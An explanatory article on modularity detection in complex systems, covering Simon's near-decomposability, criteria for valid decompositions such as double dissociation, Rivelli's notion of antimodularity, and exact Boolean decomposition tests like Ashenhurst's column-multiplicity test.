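# Modularity detection and antimodular systems: when a complex system can be divided into functional parts

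## What is a module, and what makes a decomposition valid?

Modularity detection is the search for modules in a complex system. A module is a group of elements that has so little to do with the rest of the system that someone studying the system can treat the group as one thing. A decomposition divides a system into modules and describes how they interact. Biologists look for modules in organisms, psychologists in the mind, network scientists in records of who deals with whom, and machine-learning researchers in trained neural networks. The search can fail. Roughly, a system is antimodular when nobody can get a modular description of it that serves their purpose.

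*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gave the classic account of why modules matter. Herbert Simon calls a system complex if it has many parts that interact in ways that are not simple. Someone may know every part of such a system and every law of interaction, and still be unable to work out what the whole will do. Modules make this easier because one can study each module more or less alone, then study the few interactions between them.

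### The basic description

Before searching for modules, somebody has to choose a basic description of the system, which specifies what the elements are and which relations between them count. In the engineering primer *From modularity to emergence*, Chen and Crilly (2016) define a system as a set of entities and the connections or interactions between them. By "system" they mean somebody's characterisation of a thing, not the thing itself.

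A restaurant on a busy evening can be described as a set of staff, with two people related if they speak during the shift. This gives two groups, since the cooks talk among themselves, as do the waiters, and a head chef at the counter passes messages between them. The restaurant can also be described as a set of jobs (take table four's order, grill table four's fish, carry it out, bring the bill), with two jobs related if one cannot start until the other ends. The jobs then group by table, and each group includes work in both the kitchen and the dining room. Both divisions are correct for the descriptions they start from. A manager would use the staff division to draw up rotas and the job division to find out why table four waited fifty minutes.

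Scientists have the same freedom. Simon points out that where to stop dividing a system is somewhat arbitrary. One biologist treats the cell as elementary, another a protein molecule, and another an amino acid. Scientists can also choose which relations to use, for example grouping people by who lives near whom or by who talks to whom. Grouping by distance and grouping by interaction roughly agree in most physical and biological systems, because things that interact strongly tend to be close together, but nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances. Chen and Crilly warn that a research community can easily mistake its usual characterisation of a system for the system itself. A claim that a system has or lacks modules is therefore incomplete without the basic description behind it.

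### Modules inside modules, and two ways to identify them

A module can have modules of its own. Simon uses the word hierarchy for any system of interrelated subsystems, each of which is again a hierarchy, down to some lowest level. No subsystem needs to have authority over the others, so a book with chapters, sections and paragraphs is a hierarchy. A diamond is also a hierarchy, but a very flat one, with an enormous number of carbon atoms on one level.

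Researchers identify modules in two ways. They find structural modules from the connections alone, as when a group of cooks talk mostly to each other. They identify functional modules by the job each one does, which they normally test by intervening on the module and seeing what changes. In a table lamp, the bulb is both kinds of module, since it is a separate object and its job is to give light.

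Organisms can be hard to divide into functional parts. *Parts as proxies* (2014) criticises counting an organism's parts to estimate how many functions it has, because nobody has demonstrated that the two are correlated. Many functions, perhaps most, might cross the boundaries between parts. The paper's example is the fight-or-flight response, which seems to involve much of the body at once. The philosopher Wimsatt came to a similar worry through his work on how functional organisation maps onto anatomy, a mapping he calls rich, complex and variable. He discusses a class of systems, described earlier by the biologist Richard Levins, in which the subsystems evolved together and it may be hard even to decide what the relevant subsystems are.

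### Near-decomposability

Few real systems divide into parts that do not interact at all. A thin gas comes close because its molecules barely interact, and Simon calls such a system decomposable. If the gas is denser and the interactions are weak but no longer negligible, the system is nearly decomposable. Over a short period, each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, the others do affect it, but only in aggregate, so the details of what happens inside them do not matter.

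His illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly evened out, but the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature. Once the rooms have settled internally, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperatures from then on.

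The observer sets the threshold for how weak the interactions between modules must be, and that threshold determines which modules appear. In Simon's chemical example, a threshold just below the strength of a covalent bond divides the system into its molecules, and everything weaker counts as interaction between them. Simon also notes that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, though far from rare in nature. He allows exceptions within a system. Industries in an economy form a nearly decomposable pattern, except that household consumption has strong links to most of them, so the analyst has to treat it as a special case.

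Simon saw a problem with the claim that nature is full of such systems. If there are important complex systems that are not hierarchic, they may largely escape our observation and understanding, because following them would take more memory and calculation than we have. The systems that people understand well are therefore a poor sample for judging how common modules are.

### Four criteria for a valid decomposition

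In Simon's building, links between rooms are weak, one number can represent a room, and the short description is also the useful one. Other systems have only some of these properties, and writers disagree about which of them a module needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) traces how evolutionary psychologists adopted a looser notion of module than the one in Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), and with it the view that more of the mind is modular. Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Selected Modules*, object that evolutionary psychologists use several criteria that do not pick out the same things, and wrongly treat evidence for modularity in one sense as evidence for it in another. Colombo (2013), in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, finds little agreement even on how one should discover a candidate module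 and justify the claim that it exists. It therefore helps to distinguish four criteria.

The simplest criterion is density, which requires that elements interact more within groups than between them. For example, two employees in the same department interact more, on average, than two in different departments. This criterion needs only the basic description, so it yields structural modules. The modularity score used in network science is a version of it, corrected for the links expected within groups by chance.

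A narrow interface is a separate requirement from sparse links. It means that the rest of the system needs only a summary of the part. Simon observes that someone studying the relations between two nations need not follow every dealing between their citizens. Sparse links and narrow interfaces often occur together, but a single link can carry a lot of information. If one telephone line joins two offices and a clerk reads every document aloud over it, the connection is sparse, but neither office relies on only a summary of the other.

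The third criterion is selective intervention, which requires an experiment. The psychologist Sternberg defines two subprocesses as modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. To show this, an experimenter has to find one manipulation that affects process A but not B, and another that affects B but not A.

The best-known evidence of this kind is the double dissociation, in which disabling one part harms function A but not B, and disabling another harms B but not A. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) recounts that the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955. Teuber wanted stronger evidence than a one-way result. If a brain injury ruins a patient's visual discrimination but spares touch, the two may still depend on the same region, and vision may simply be more fragile. A second patient with an injury elsewhere and the reverse pattern makes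 that explanation much less plausible.

Two patients with memory loss illustrate this reasoning. HM, after surgery on both temporal lobes, could repeat a string of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the dominant model of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. KF, after a severe head injury, learned new material normally but could recall only the first of two digits he heard. Under the dominant model, such a severe short-term deficit should have impaired his learning, so psychologists moved towards models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken material.

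Davies stresses that this is inference to the best explanation, not proof, and he draws on the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice to show where it can go wrong. A single system could perform both tasks, with performance on task 2 declining in proportion to damage while performance on task 1 holds up well and then collapses. A patient with 40 per cent damage might then score 95 on task 1 and 60 on task 2, while a patient with 90 per cent damage might score 2 and 10. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does the reverse. This looks like a double dissociation, although there is only one system and the second patient is worse at both tasks. Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each task: the first must score higher than the second on task 1 and lower on task 2. Damage to one system with one kind of resource cannot produce this pattern,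 provided that more damage never improves performance.

Even a double dissociation does not guarantee separate modules. If one patient is blind in a small patch of the visual field and another is blind in a different patch, the pair shows a perfect double dissociation, yet the cells serving the two patches belong to one continuous sheet rather than two functional units. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett built an artificial network with a single route and a single mechanism, and found apparent double dissociations that they attributed to the tails of a bell curve of performance. *Double dissociation without modularity* examines a double dissociation between reading concrete and abstract words in a damaged artificial network. These cases count against treating a double dissociation as decisive, but it still carries some weight because separate modules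 do predict one.

The last criterion is economy, meaning that the modular description should be shorter or more useful than the full one. Simon gives the example of an eight-by-eight array of 64 letters built from four distinct two-by-two blocks, each of which recurs. The array can be described by naming the four blocks, naming the two larger patterns they form, and then writing the whole array in terms of those patterns. This takes seven definitions, each with one name and four symbols, for a total of 35 symbols. An array with no redundancy would be its own simplest description. Usefulness is harder to measure than length because it depends on what the observer wants to do. Chen and Crilly make complexity depend on the observer's aims too, calling a system complex when we do not understand it well enough to realise our objectives.

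These criteria can disagree even in very small systems. Simon's array meets the economy criterion although its letters do not interact. A toy clock with six parts is another example. A weight and a pendulum act on a toothed wheel, and these three parts produce the ticks. A counting wheel lifts a hammer, which strikes a bell after every sixty ticks. The only contact between the two groups occurs when each tick advances the counting wheel by one tooth. Four of the five contacts lie inside the groups, so the division does well on density. The interface is also narrow, because the bell group depends on the other only for the ticks.

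Removing the hammer leaves the clock ticking, but removing the pendulum stops both the ticking and the chime. This is a one-way dissociation, so the division fails the double-dissociation test. It passes Sternberg's test, which requires that each process can change without the other. A longer pendulum increases the time between ticks but leaves the count at sixty, and a counting wheel with more teeth changes the count but not the time between ticks. By this test, the two processes are modules. Sternberg warns against confusing the dissociation of subprocesses with the more familiar dissociation of tasks. The two tests give different results for the clock because sounding the chime is a task that needs both groups of parts, while counting to sixty is a process that belongs to one.

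### How hard the search is

A criterion is useful only once someone finds a division that meets it. Ten elements can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. A good algorithm avoids trying them all, and complexity theorists study how the number of steps it needs grows with the size of the problem.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For a hundred elements, n³ is one million steps, which a computer can run almost instantly. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰ on the same input, too many for any computer to finish.

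NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which someone given the right evidence can confirm a "yes" answer in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a network has a division that scores above some threshold, provided the score is quick to compute. Checking a proposed division is then easy, even though finding one may be hard. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it.

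An NP-hard problem can still be tackled with an approximation algorithm or a heuristic. An approximation algorithm may miss the best answer, but it guarantees one within a stated distance of it, say at least half the best possible score. A heuristic often does well but guarantees nothing. When cognitive scientists find that their account of a mental capacity describes an intractable computation, some propose that the mind carries it out by heuristics. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) criticise this move in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, and would rather revise the account of what the mind computes.

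Another approach is to exploit a quantity that is small in the problem. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that may grow very fast with one chosen quantity k but grows only as a fixed power of n. For a system with n = 1,000 elements and k = 10, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about a million. An algorithm that takes nᵏ steps would need 10³⁰, and it does not qualify because its power of n increases with k. This approach helps only if k is small in the systems that people study.

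NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem is both exact and fast on every input, but typical inputs may still be easy. A network from a real cell or company may be nothing like the contrived ones on which every known algorithm is slow. But a method that has been fast on a hundred networks isn't guaranteed to be fast on the next one.

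## What does it mean to call a system antimodular?

The philosopher of science Luca Rivelli calls a system antimodular when an observer cannot get a modular description of it that serves the observer's purpose. The term covers both systems that have no modules and systems whose modules take too much computation to find. Rivelli set out the idea in his doctoral thesis, *Modularity, Antimodularity and Explanation in Complex Systems* (2015), and again in a chapter of *On the Cognitive, Ethical, and Scientific Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (eds. Don Berkich and Matteo Vincenzo d'Alfonso, 2019).

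Rivelli treats modularity as a feature of descriptions rather than of things in themselves. He wants a description with several levels, with modules inside modules, so a reader can choose how much detail to take in. For an antimodular system, the observer has only the basic description.

### Two causes

One reason a system can be antimodular is that its basic description contains no modules. For example, if every element interacts equally strongly with every other, no group stands out from the rest. Rivelli calls this intrinsic antimodularity, and a better algorithm or faster computer would not reveal any modules.

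The other cause is that searching for modules takes too long. The basic description may or may not contain modules, but it is so large, and the observer needs such precision, that no suitable algorithm finishes in a reasonable time. A faster algorithm's answer would be too rough to use.

Under the thesis's definition, a system is antimodular if it has no modular description or if finding one would take too much computation. The abstract of Rivelli's 2019 chapter includes only the second cause, and judges the amount of computation relative to the system's size and the precision required. The two definitions give different results for small systems. If ten elements all interact equally, a computer can quickly try every division and find that none separates strong interactions from weak ones. The system has no modular description, but the abstract's definition excludes it because the search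 took so little computation. The body of the chapter includes both causes, and counts the first, intrinsic antimodularity, as one case of antimodularity. This wider definition fits the idea better, since the observer is left with only the basic description in either case.

A system can also lack functional modules even when its connections look modular. Imagine two office buildings, each with its own network of fire alarms, and one thin wire between them. The system has two modules if we judge by the density of connections. But if the faintest signal along the wire sets off every alarm in the second building, nobody can predict what one network will do without watching the other. Rivelli argues more generally that elements may respond very strongly to weak inputs. The observer then loses the advantage Simon found in nearly decomposable systems, where each part behaves almost independently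 over short periods.

Some network scientists use "antimodular" in an unrelated sense, for a network with more links between groups than within them. A network of buyers and sellers, linked by sales, is one example, because buyers rarely buy from each other. Its two groups may be easy to find, so it need not be antimodular in Rivelli's sense. Escobar, Kim and Gershenson use the word in *Effects of Antimodularity and Multiscale Influence in Random Boolean Networks* for a type of random Boolean network, which is a set of on/off elements that each follow a randomly chosen rule. They found that their antimodular networks behaved much like standard ones, while modular networks had more complex dynamics.

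### The observer's purpose

Whether a rough answer is good enough depends on the observer's purpose. Suppose a fast algorithm sorts 10,000 genes into groups and puts 200 of them in the wrong ones. A biologist deciding which group to study first can still use the result. A biologist who wants to predict what will happen if a particular gene stops working can't rely on it, because that gene might be among the 200 and nobody knows which they are. If no feasible method does better, the network is antimodular for the second biologist but not for the first, even though both use the same basic description of it.

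Rivelli asks for a modular description that is valid as well as useful. The description is invalid if its modules would together behave very differently from the original system. One check is to run it as a computer simulation and compare the results with the real system. He accepts that this is not always possible. For example, psychologists' block diagrams of the mind help people understand it but have too little detail to run as programs.

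### Which explanations it blocks

Rivelli cares about antimodularity because he thinks several kinds of scientific explanation depend on modules. In the thesis, he writes that antimodularity hinders mechanistic, deductive-nomological and computational explanation. The chapter concentrates on mechanistic and functional explanation, and treats computational explanation as a common form of functional explanation.

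A mechanistic explanation shows how the activities and organisation of a system's parts produce a phenomenon. To explain how the heart moves blood, a physiologist identifies the chambers and valves, says that chambers contract and valves stop backflow, and describes the timing that coordinates them. If the heart were antimodular, the physiologist would have to explain how it moves blood in terms of its elementary parts, perhaps molecule by molecule. Rivelli thinks nobody could understand such an account of a large system.

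This matters to Rivelli because he holds that an explanation must be intelligible to someone. Other philosophers, notably Carl Craver, hold that the mechanism itself is the explanation, whether or not anyone understands it. Rivelli concedes that on their view the low-level mechanism would still explain the phenomenon. So whether antimodularity prevents mechanistic explanation or only makes it hard to follow depends partly on what an explanation is.

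A functional explanation divides a capacity into simpler capacities. A postal service delivers letters by collecting, sorting and carrying them, and sorting in turn involves reading addresses and choosing bags. Without intermediate levels such as sorting, the observer must relate a huge number of elementary functions to one another and to the overall capacity all at once. Rivelli thinks antimodularity damages functional explanation more than mechanistic explanation. He argues that a functional diagram nobody can understand explains nothing, because there is no physical mechanism to fall back on.

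A computational explanation of a phenomenon is a program that produces it. For example, a psychologist might explain children's mistakes in subtraction with a program that makes the same mistakes. If the program has separate procedures for comparing digits and for borrowing, the psychologist can trace a mistake to one of them. A program of a million interdependent instructions might reproduce every mistake without helping the psychologist understand why children make them.

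A deductive-nomological explanation derives a phenomenon from general laws and particular conditions. For example, tomorrow's temperatures in Simon's building follow from the laws of heat flow, today's temperatures and the insulation. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, the derivation needs only one temperature per room. Nobody can find such a shortcut in an antimodular system, but the longer derivation from the full set of equations would be just as valid if someone could carry it out. It is therefore too strong to say that antimodularity blocks this kind of explanation, unless one agrees with Rivelli that explanations must be intelligible. The chapter says only that antimodularity affects deductive-nomological explanation too, and leaves the argument for later work.

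### Why topological explanation survives

A topological explanation appeals to a mathematical property of the pattern of connections. The classic example is the city of Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four areas of land. No walk could cross every bridge exactly once. On such a walk, a walker would leave each area as often as they entered it, except where the walk started or ended, so at most two areas could have an odd number of bridges, but in Königsberg all four did. The explanation requires only counting the bridges at each area, without sorting the areas into modules.

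The thesis says that antimodularity leaves topological explanation unaffected. The chapter says that antimodularity even enables it, since a lack of modules can itself be a topological property. For instance, a network might have no separate groups, which might explain why a disturbance that starts anywhere soon reaches the whole network.

Huneman (2018), in *Diversifying the picture of explanations in biological sciences*, argues that recent science relies heavily on topological explanations, especially because researchers must model large data sets and cannot practically track what every entity does. These are also the conditions that produce the kind of antimodularity in which detecting modules takes too much computation. The two accounts have a common background, as Rivelli's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists Huneman as one of his thesis supervisors.

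However, some topological properties are hard to compute, so a topological explanation can be infeasible to find even when it doesn't need modules. Counting bridges is quick even for an enormous city. But if the walker wants to visit every area exactly once, instead of crossing every bridge once, deciding whether a route exists is NP-hard for networks in general.

### Explanatory emergence

Rivelli uses a wider term, explanatory emergence, for any system that resists an understandable explanation for computational reasons. Antimodularity is meant to be one case. Another could arise if medical researchers wanted to find the smallest set of mutations such that every patient with a disease has at least one of them. Finding this set is an NP-hard problem that doesn't involve modules. If the researchers had to settle for an approximation too rough to explain the disease, the disease would be explanatorily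 emergent for them.

Philosophers often use "emergence" for properties of a whole that its parts lack. Rivelli follows a different usage, in which something emerges when it surprises the observer. An antimodular system is surprising because it has no explanation that anyone can follow, even though all its elements and relations are known.

Antimodularity only partly fits under this heading. The ten equally connected elements have no modules, but anyone can understand them from the basic description. Even a very large system may be intelligible if it is regular. A physicist can describe one carbon atom in a diamond and its four neighbours, then say that the rest of the crystal repeats the pattern. Rivelli might answer that the repeated pattern is itself a module, because he also counts network motifs, small patterns of connection that recur across a network, as a form of modularity. That would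 make the diamond modular, but not the ten elements. A system without modules is hard to understand only if it is also too large and irregular to grasp element by element.

### How likely is it?

Rivelli's thesis concludes that scientists are quite likely to encounter antimodularity, at least in systems biology, the field that studies how the components of a cell or organism work together. Biologists in this field build large databases of interactions between proteins and genes, then use algorithms to look for structure in them. The 2019 chapter is more cautious, stating that antimodularity could begin to hold back entire branches of science very soon, in the distant future, or never.

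As evidence, the chapter cites limits that researchers report for their own methods. One group reported in 2007 that the slowest step of its algorithm restricted it to networks of about 10,000 nodes. A 2011 comparison of algorithms covered networks of 10,000 and 100,000 nodes but left out networks of 500,000 for lack of time. In a yeast gene regulation network with only 688 nodes and 1,079 links, one of the fastest accurate programs for finding motifs would need more than six months to find motifs of eight nodes, almost ten years for nine, and over two centuries for ten.

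These figures show that particular programs become too slow, but Rivelli needs to show more than that. Biologists can find motifs of three or four nodes, and the chapter gives no example of a scientist who needed a ten-node motif to explain something. It also reports that some newer approximate methods for finding groups are quite precise and take time roughly proportional to network size, although many of the fast methods slow down on dense networks.

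Scientists can also narrow the search with knowledge from outside the basic description. If a biologist already knows that two proteins never occur in the same part of the cell, an algorithm can skip every division that puts them together. Rivelli acknowledges this, and he is reasonably sure that biological systems are modular at some levels. But he worries that scientists will apply a successful method to larger systems and may eventually reach one that is too large for it.

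He also expects few reports of antimodularity even if it is common, because researchers seldom publish failures. This is plausible, but it makes his estimate hard to test, since reports would also be scarce if antimodularity were rare. A failed search for modules would not always matter to the scientists involved. Brigandt, Green and O'Malley warn in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation* against expecting all of systems biology to aim at mechanistic explanations, since some of it may aim at topological ones.

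### Natural kinds

The thesis ends with some openly speculative arguments, including one about natural kinds. A natural kind, such as gold, is a grouping that is supposed to reflect how the world is, rather than what people find convenient. Rivelli suggests that natural kinds may be modules that people have detected. Finding the best modular description is computationally hard, so people probably haven't found it, and on this view our natural kinds are unlikely to be the best way to divide up the world.

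The argument depends on first treating kinds such as gold as detected modules, which someone who thinks gold is a kind because of its atomic number has no reason to do. The inference from hardness is also weak, because nobody has shown that the world is one of the hard cases. Chemists also identified gold by experimenting, since they could melt things, weigh them and dissolve them in acid, rather than by running an algorithm on a fixed list of interactions.

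Rivelli also speculates that as researchers rely more on computers to find modules and simulate complex systems, they may produce more and more explanations that no human can understand. He thinks this would be a historic change in science, and that it may be about to happen or may already have happened.

### Earlier accounts of systems that resist division

The idea that some systems cannot be explained part by part is much older than Rivelli's term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* describes how neovitalists such as Hans Driesch and Henri Bergson denied that physical and chemical components could fully explain living things, and concluded that non-physical forces or entities must be involved. Rivelli's claim requires no such forces or entities, and the elements and relations in an antimodular system may be entirely physical and completely known.

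Simon is much closer, since he suspected that we might not be able to understand complex systems that lack a hierarchy. Rivelli adds that we can also fail to understand a system that has a hierarchy, if finding it takes too much calculation.

Wimsatt discussed the difficulty of deciding what a system's relevant subsystems are, which can arise before anyone runs an algorithm. Computing speed would not help a biologist choose whether to begin with organs, cell types or chemical reactions, and Rivelli's account assumes that choice has already been made.

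William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) describes how scientists study a system before they know whether it can be divided. Biologists provisionally assume that it can, split its activity into simpler operations, and try to locate each operation in a part. This assumption may be wrong, because in some systems the organisation of the whole largely determines what each part does, and studying a part alone reveals little about its role. Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposition as a research strategy, and its failure can lead scientists to revise their ideas about what the parts are.

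Rivelli thinks scientists can seldom escape antimodularity by changing the basic description of a system, because each science more or less fixes its own. Molecular biologists, for example, describe organisms in terms of molecules and their interactions. He adds that the question needs more thought, and there is reason to doubt his answer. *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* (Jaeger and Monk, 2021) looks for modules in how a system behaves over time instead of in its structure. With this approach, a biologist can keep the same molecules in the description but change which relations between them count.

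### Is antimodularity a fact about the system?

An obvious objection is that the concept combines a fact about the system with a fact about our computers. Intrinsic antimodularity depends only on the basic description and on what counts as a module. Antimodularity that arises because detection takes too much computation also depends on the available algorithms and machines, and on how long the observer will wait. The search for ten-node motifs in yeast would take over two centuries, but a computer a thousand times faster would finish it in about two and a half months without any change in the yeast.

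Rivelli replies that when a system is antimodular because its modules take too much computation to find, its antimodularity is pragmatic but also objective. Finding the division with the highest modularity score is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, this sets a limit that faster computers cannot remove, and Rivelli compares that limit to a logical law.

The reply works for the problem in general but not for any one system. NP-hardness is a property of a problem that covers infinitely many possible networks. A single network has a fixed best division, or several that tie, and some short program would print it, though nobody knows which program. Proving that the general problem is hard therefore does not show that the network a biologist is studying is one of the hard cases.

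The reply also leaves out systems that Rivelli counts as antimodular because the algorithm, though it runs in polynomial time, is still too slow for the observer. Faster computers make a large difference for these systems. If the number of steps grows as n³, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a system ten times larger in the same time. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the same computer can handle only about ten more elements. A system may therefore stop being antimodular within a few years if the steps grow as n³, but may remain antimodular indefinitely if they grow as 2ⁿ.

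The concept is still useful if whoever applies it states which basic description and method they used, how precise the answer had to be, and how much computing time they allowed. Without these details, "This network is antimodular" could mean either that the network has no modules or that the program ran out of time. The person making the claim often will not know which is true, because a program can stop without finding a good division even when one exists.

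Under Rivelli's definition, an approximate description removes the problem if it is good enough for the observer's purpose. But a high-scoring division may not be a good description, because it can score almost as well as the best one and still put many elements in different groups. Rivelli thinks this is most dangerous in systems whose elements respond disproportionately to small inputs, where a few misplaced groups could make the description's predictions completely wrong. In the example of the two office buildings, an algorithm that ignored the thin wire would score almost as well but fail to predict that a fire in one building sets off every alarm in the other.

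## When does no modular description exist?

When a search for modules fails, a better search might still succeed. Showing intrinsic antimodularity, Rivelli's term for a system having no modules at all, requires an exact test that can rule out every possible division. Such tests exist for Boolean functions, which describe systems that compute an answer from their inputs, and for Markov chains, which describe systems that change over time with some randomness.

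### Ashenhurst's test

A Boolean function takes several inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns a single 0 or 1. Its basic description is a truth table, which lists the output for every setting of the inputs. Designers of switching circuits often want to put some of the inputs into a separate block that passes only one bit to the rest of the circuit. This block is a module with the narrowest possible interface. If A is the group of inputs to the block and B is the remaining inputs, the function f splits when f(A, B) = F(g(A), B) for some functions g and F. The module computes the bit g(A), and the rest of the circuit computes F from that bit and B.

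Robert Ashenhurst worked out an exact test in the 1950s for whether a one-bit module can replace the group of inputs. The test uses a table with one column for each setting of the group, one row for each setting of the remaining inputs, and the function's output in each cell. A one-bit module can replace the group if and only if the table has at most two distinct columns. The lecture slides *Functional Decomposition* call the number of distinct columns the column multiplicity.

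If the table has only two distinct columns, the module's bit can indicate which one applies, and the rest of the circuit needs no other information from the group. Conversely, if a one-bit module exists, all the settings for which it returns 0 must have the same column, and so must all the settings for which it returns 1. Curtis extended the test to modules with k output bits, which can replace the group exactly when the table has at most 2ᵏ distinct columns.

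A single input always passes, as does the group of all the inputs, so only the groups in between are interesting.

### Three small functions

Three-input XOR returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If we group two of the inputs, the settings 00 and 11 give the same output for each value of the third input, and so do 01 and 10, so the module only needs to output whether its two inputs differ. Since the three inputs play identical roles, the function splits under every grouping. According to *Modular Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (Bioch, 2002), the only functions that split under every grouping are XOR, AND and OR applied to all the inputs, possibly with some inputs reversed.

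The next function compares two numbers, A and B, each written with two binary digits, and returns 1 if A is greater than B. It seems natural to put the digits of A in one module and the digits of B in another. The table for grouping the digits of A has a column for each value of A:

| | A = 0 | A = 1 | A = 2 | A = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
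| B = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four columns are different, so a module for A would need two output bits and might as well pass on both digits unchanged. Grouping the digits of B fails in the same way. But the function does split if we group the low digit of A with the low digit of B:

| High digits of A and B | Low digits 0, 0 | Low digits 0, 1 | Low digits 1, 0 | Low digits 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
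| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Here only the column for 1, 0 differs from the others. The module computes whether A has the larger low digit, which matters only when the high digits are equal. No other group of two or three inputs passes the test. Someone who tried only the natural grouping would wrongly conclude that the function has no modules.

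Three-input majority returns 1 when at least two of its inputs are 1. If we group two of the inputs, the setting 00 has a column of 0s, because the third input cannot produce a majority alone, and 11 has a column of 1s. For 01 and 10, the output equals the third input. That makes three distinct columns, and by symmetry every pair gives the same result, so majority has no one-bit modules.

The rows of the table help explain the failure. When the third input is 0, the output depends on whether both inputs in the pair are 1. When the third input is 1, it depends on whether at least one of them is 1. One bit cannot carry both pieces of information. Bioch gives an equivalent test, in which every row must be all 0s, all 1s, one fixed pattern, or the exact opposite of that pattern.

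Engineers can still build the majority function from simple parts, for example by taking the AND of each pair of inputs and then the OR of the results. But each input then goes to two parts, so no part is the only one that uses its inputs. Whether a function counts as decomposable therefore depends on the form of decomposition. *A comparison of modified reconstructability analysis and Ashenhurst‐Curtis decomposition of Boolean functions* tests the two methods on functions of three inputs. Modified reconstructability analysis did better on a measure of complexity suited to machine learning, but the two were comparable in the number of gates their circuits needed.

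### Hierarchies of modules

A large function can have modules inside modules. One of Bioch's examples has seven inputs, which we can think of as people voting yes or no. The final decision is the majority of three votes. Persons 1, 2 and 3 form a committee that casts the first vote by majority. Person 4 casts the second. The third vote is yes if person 7 says yes or if persons 5 and 6 both do. The committee is a module, and so is the group of persons 5, 6 and 7, which contains the smaller module of persons 5 and 6. The committee contains no smaller modules except its individual members, because it decides by three-way majority.

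Two modules can also overlap without either containing the other. By Ashenhurst's three-modules theorem, which Bioch traces to an earlier author, Singer, the shared part and the two leftover parts are then also modules, and a single operation (AND, OR or XOR) joins all three. For example, suppose that a circuit returns 1 if input 3 is 1, at least one of inputs 1 and 2 is 1, and at least one of inputs 4 and 5 is 1. Inputs 1, 2 and 3 form a module, as do inputs 3, 4 and 5. AND joins the shared input 3 to the two leftover pairs.

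One tree can record every module of a function. For a function that depends on all n of its inputs, the tree has at most 2n − 1 nodes, even when the number of modules grows exponentially with n. Researchers have no such guarantee for neural networks, where several incompatible decompositions may pass the same test.

An exact test can still be slow. A truth table for 30 inputs has over a billion entries, so people usually describe large functions with formulas. Bioch shows that, given a formula written as an OR of ANDs, deciding whether a particular group is a module is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers can be checked in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P equals NP. Three settings of the group and two rows are enough to prove a "no" by showing three distinct columns, but proving a "yes" requires ruling out a third column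 anywhere in the table.

The problem is much easier for monotone functions, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Majority is monotone, unlike XOR. For a monotone function of n inputs, Bioch's algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to mn, where m is the number of minimal groups of inputs for which setting them to 1 is enough to make the output 1. Three-input majority has three such groups.

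### Wider interfaces

Allowing a module more output bits makes the test easier to pass, but the module may then be worthless because it doesn't shorten the description. Suppose we group eight inputs of any ten-input function. The other two inputs have four settings, so each column has four entries and can have only 16 possible patterns. Four bits can therefore always replace the eight inputs, whatever the function is. But the module must produce four bits for each of the group's 256 settings, which takes 1,024 entries, as many as the original truth table.

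Other wide interfaces do save table entries. *Practical Boolean Decomposition for Delay-driven LUT Mapping* (2024) uses a version of the test in which the module and the rest of the circuit may share inputs. In its example, three blocks with five inputs each replace a function of eight inputs. Two of the blocks compute one bit each, and the third combines these bits with three of the original inputs. The tables for the three blocks have 96 entries in total, while the table for the whole function has 256.

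### Most functions have no modules

We can count how many functions split. A function of four inputs has a truth table with 16 entries, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions. If we group two of the inputs, the table has four columns of four entries, and each column can have any of 16 patterns.

If all the columns are identical, there are 16 possibilities. If there are exactly two patterns, we can choose them in 120 ways and assign them to the four columns in 14 ways, which gives 1,680 possibilities. So 1,696 functions, or 2.6 per cent, split for this pair. For functions of three inputs, the same calculation gives 88 out of 256, or 34 per cent.

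The proportion of functions that split falls extremely fast as inputs are added. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions of ten inputs. If a group has s inputs, the module's table has 2ˢ entries, and the table for the rest of the circuit has 2¹¹⁻ˢ, because it takes the module's bit and the other 10 − s inputs. Together the two tables have at most 516 entries, when s is 2 or 9, so each group allows at most 2⁵¹⁶ functions. There are fewer than 2¹⁰ possible groups, so at most 2⁵²⁶ functions, fewer than one in 10¹⁴⁹, split under at least one grouping.

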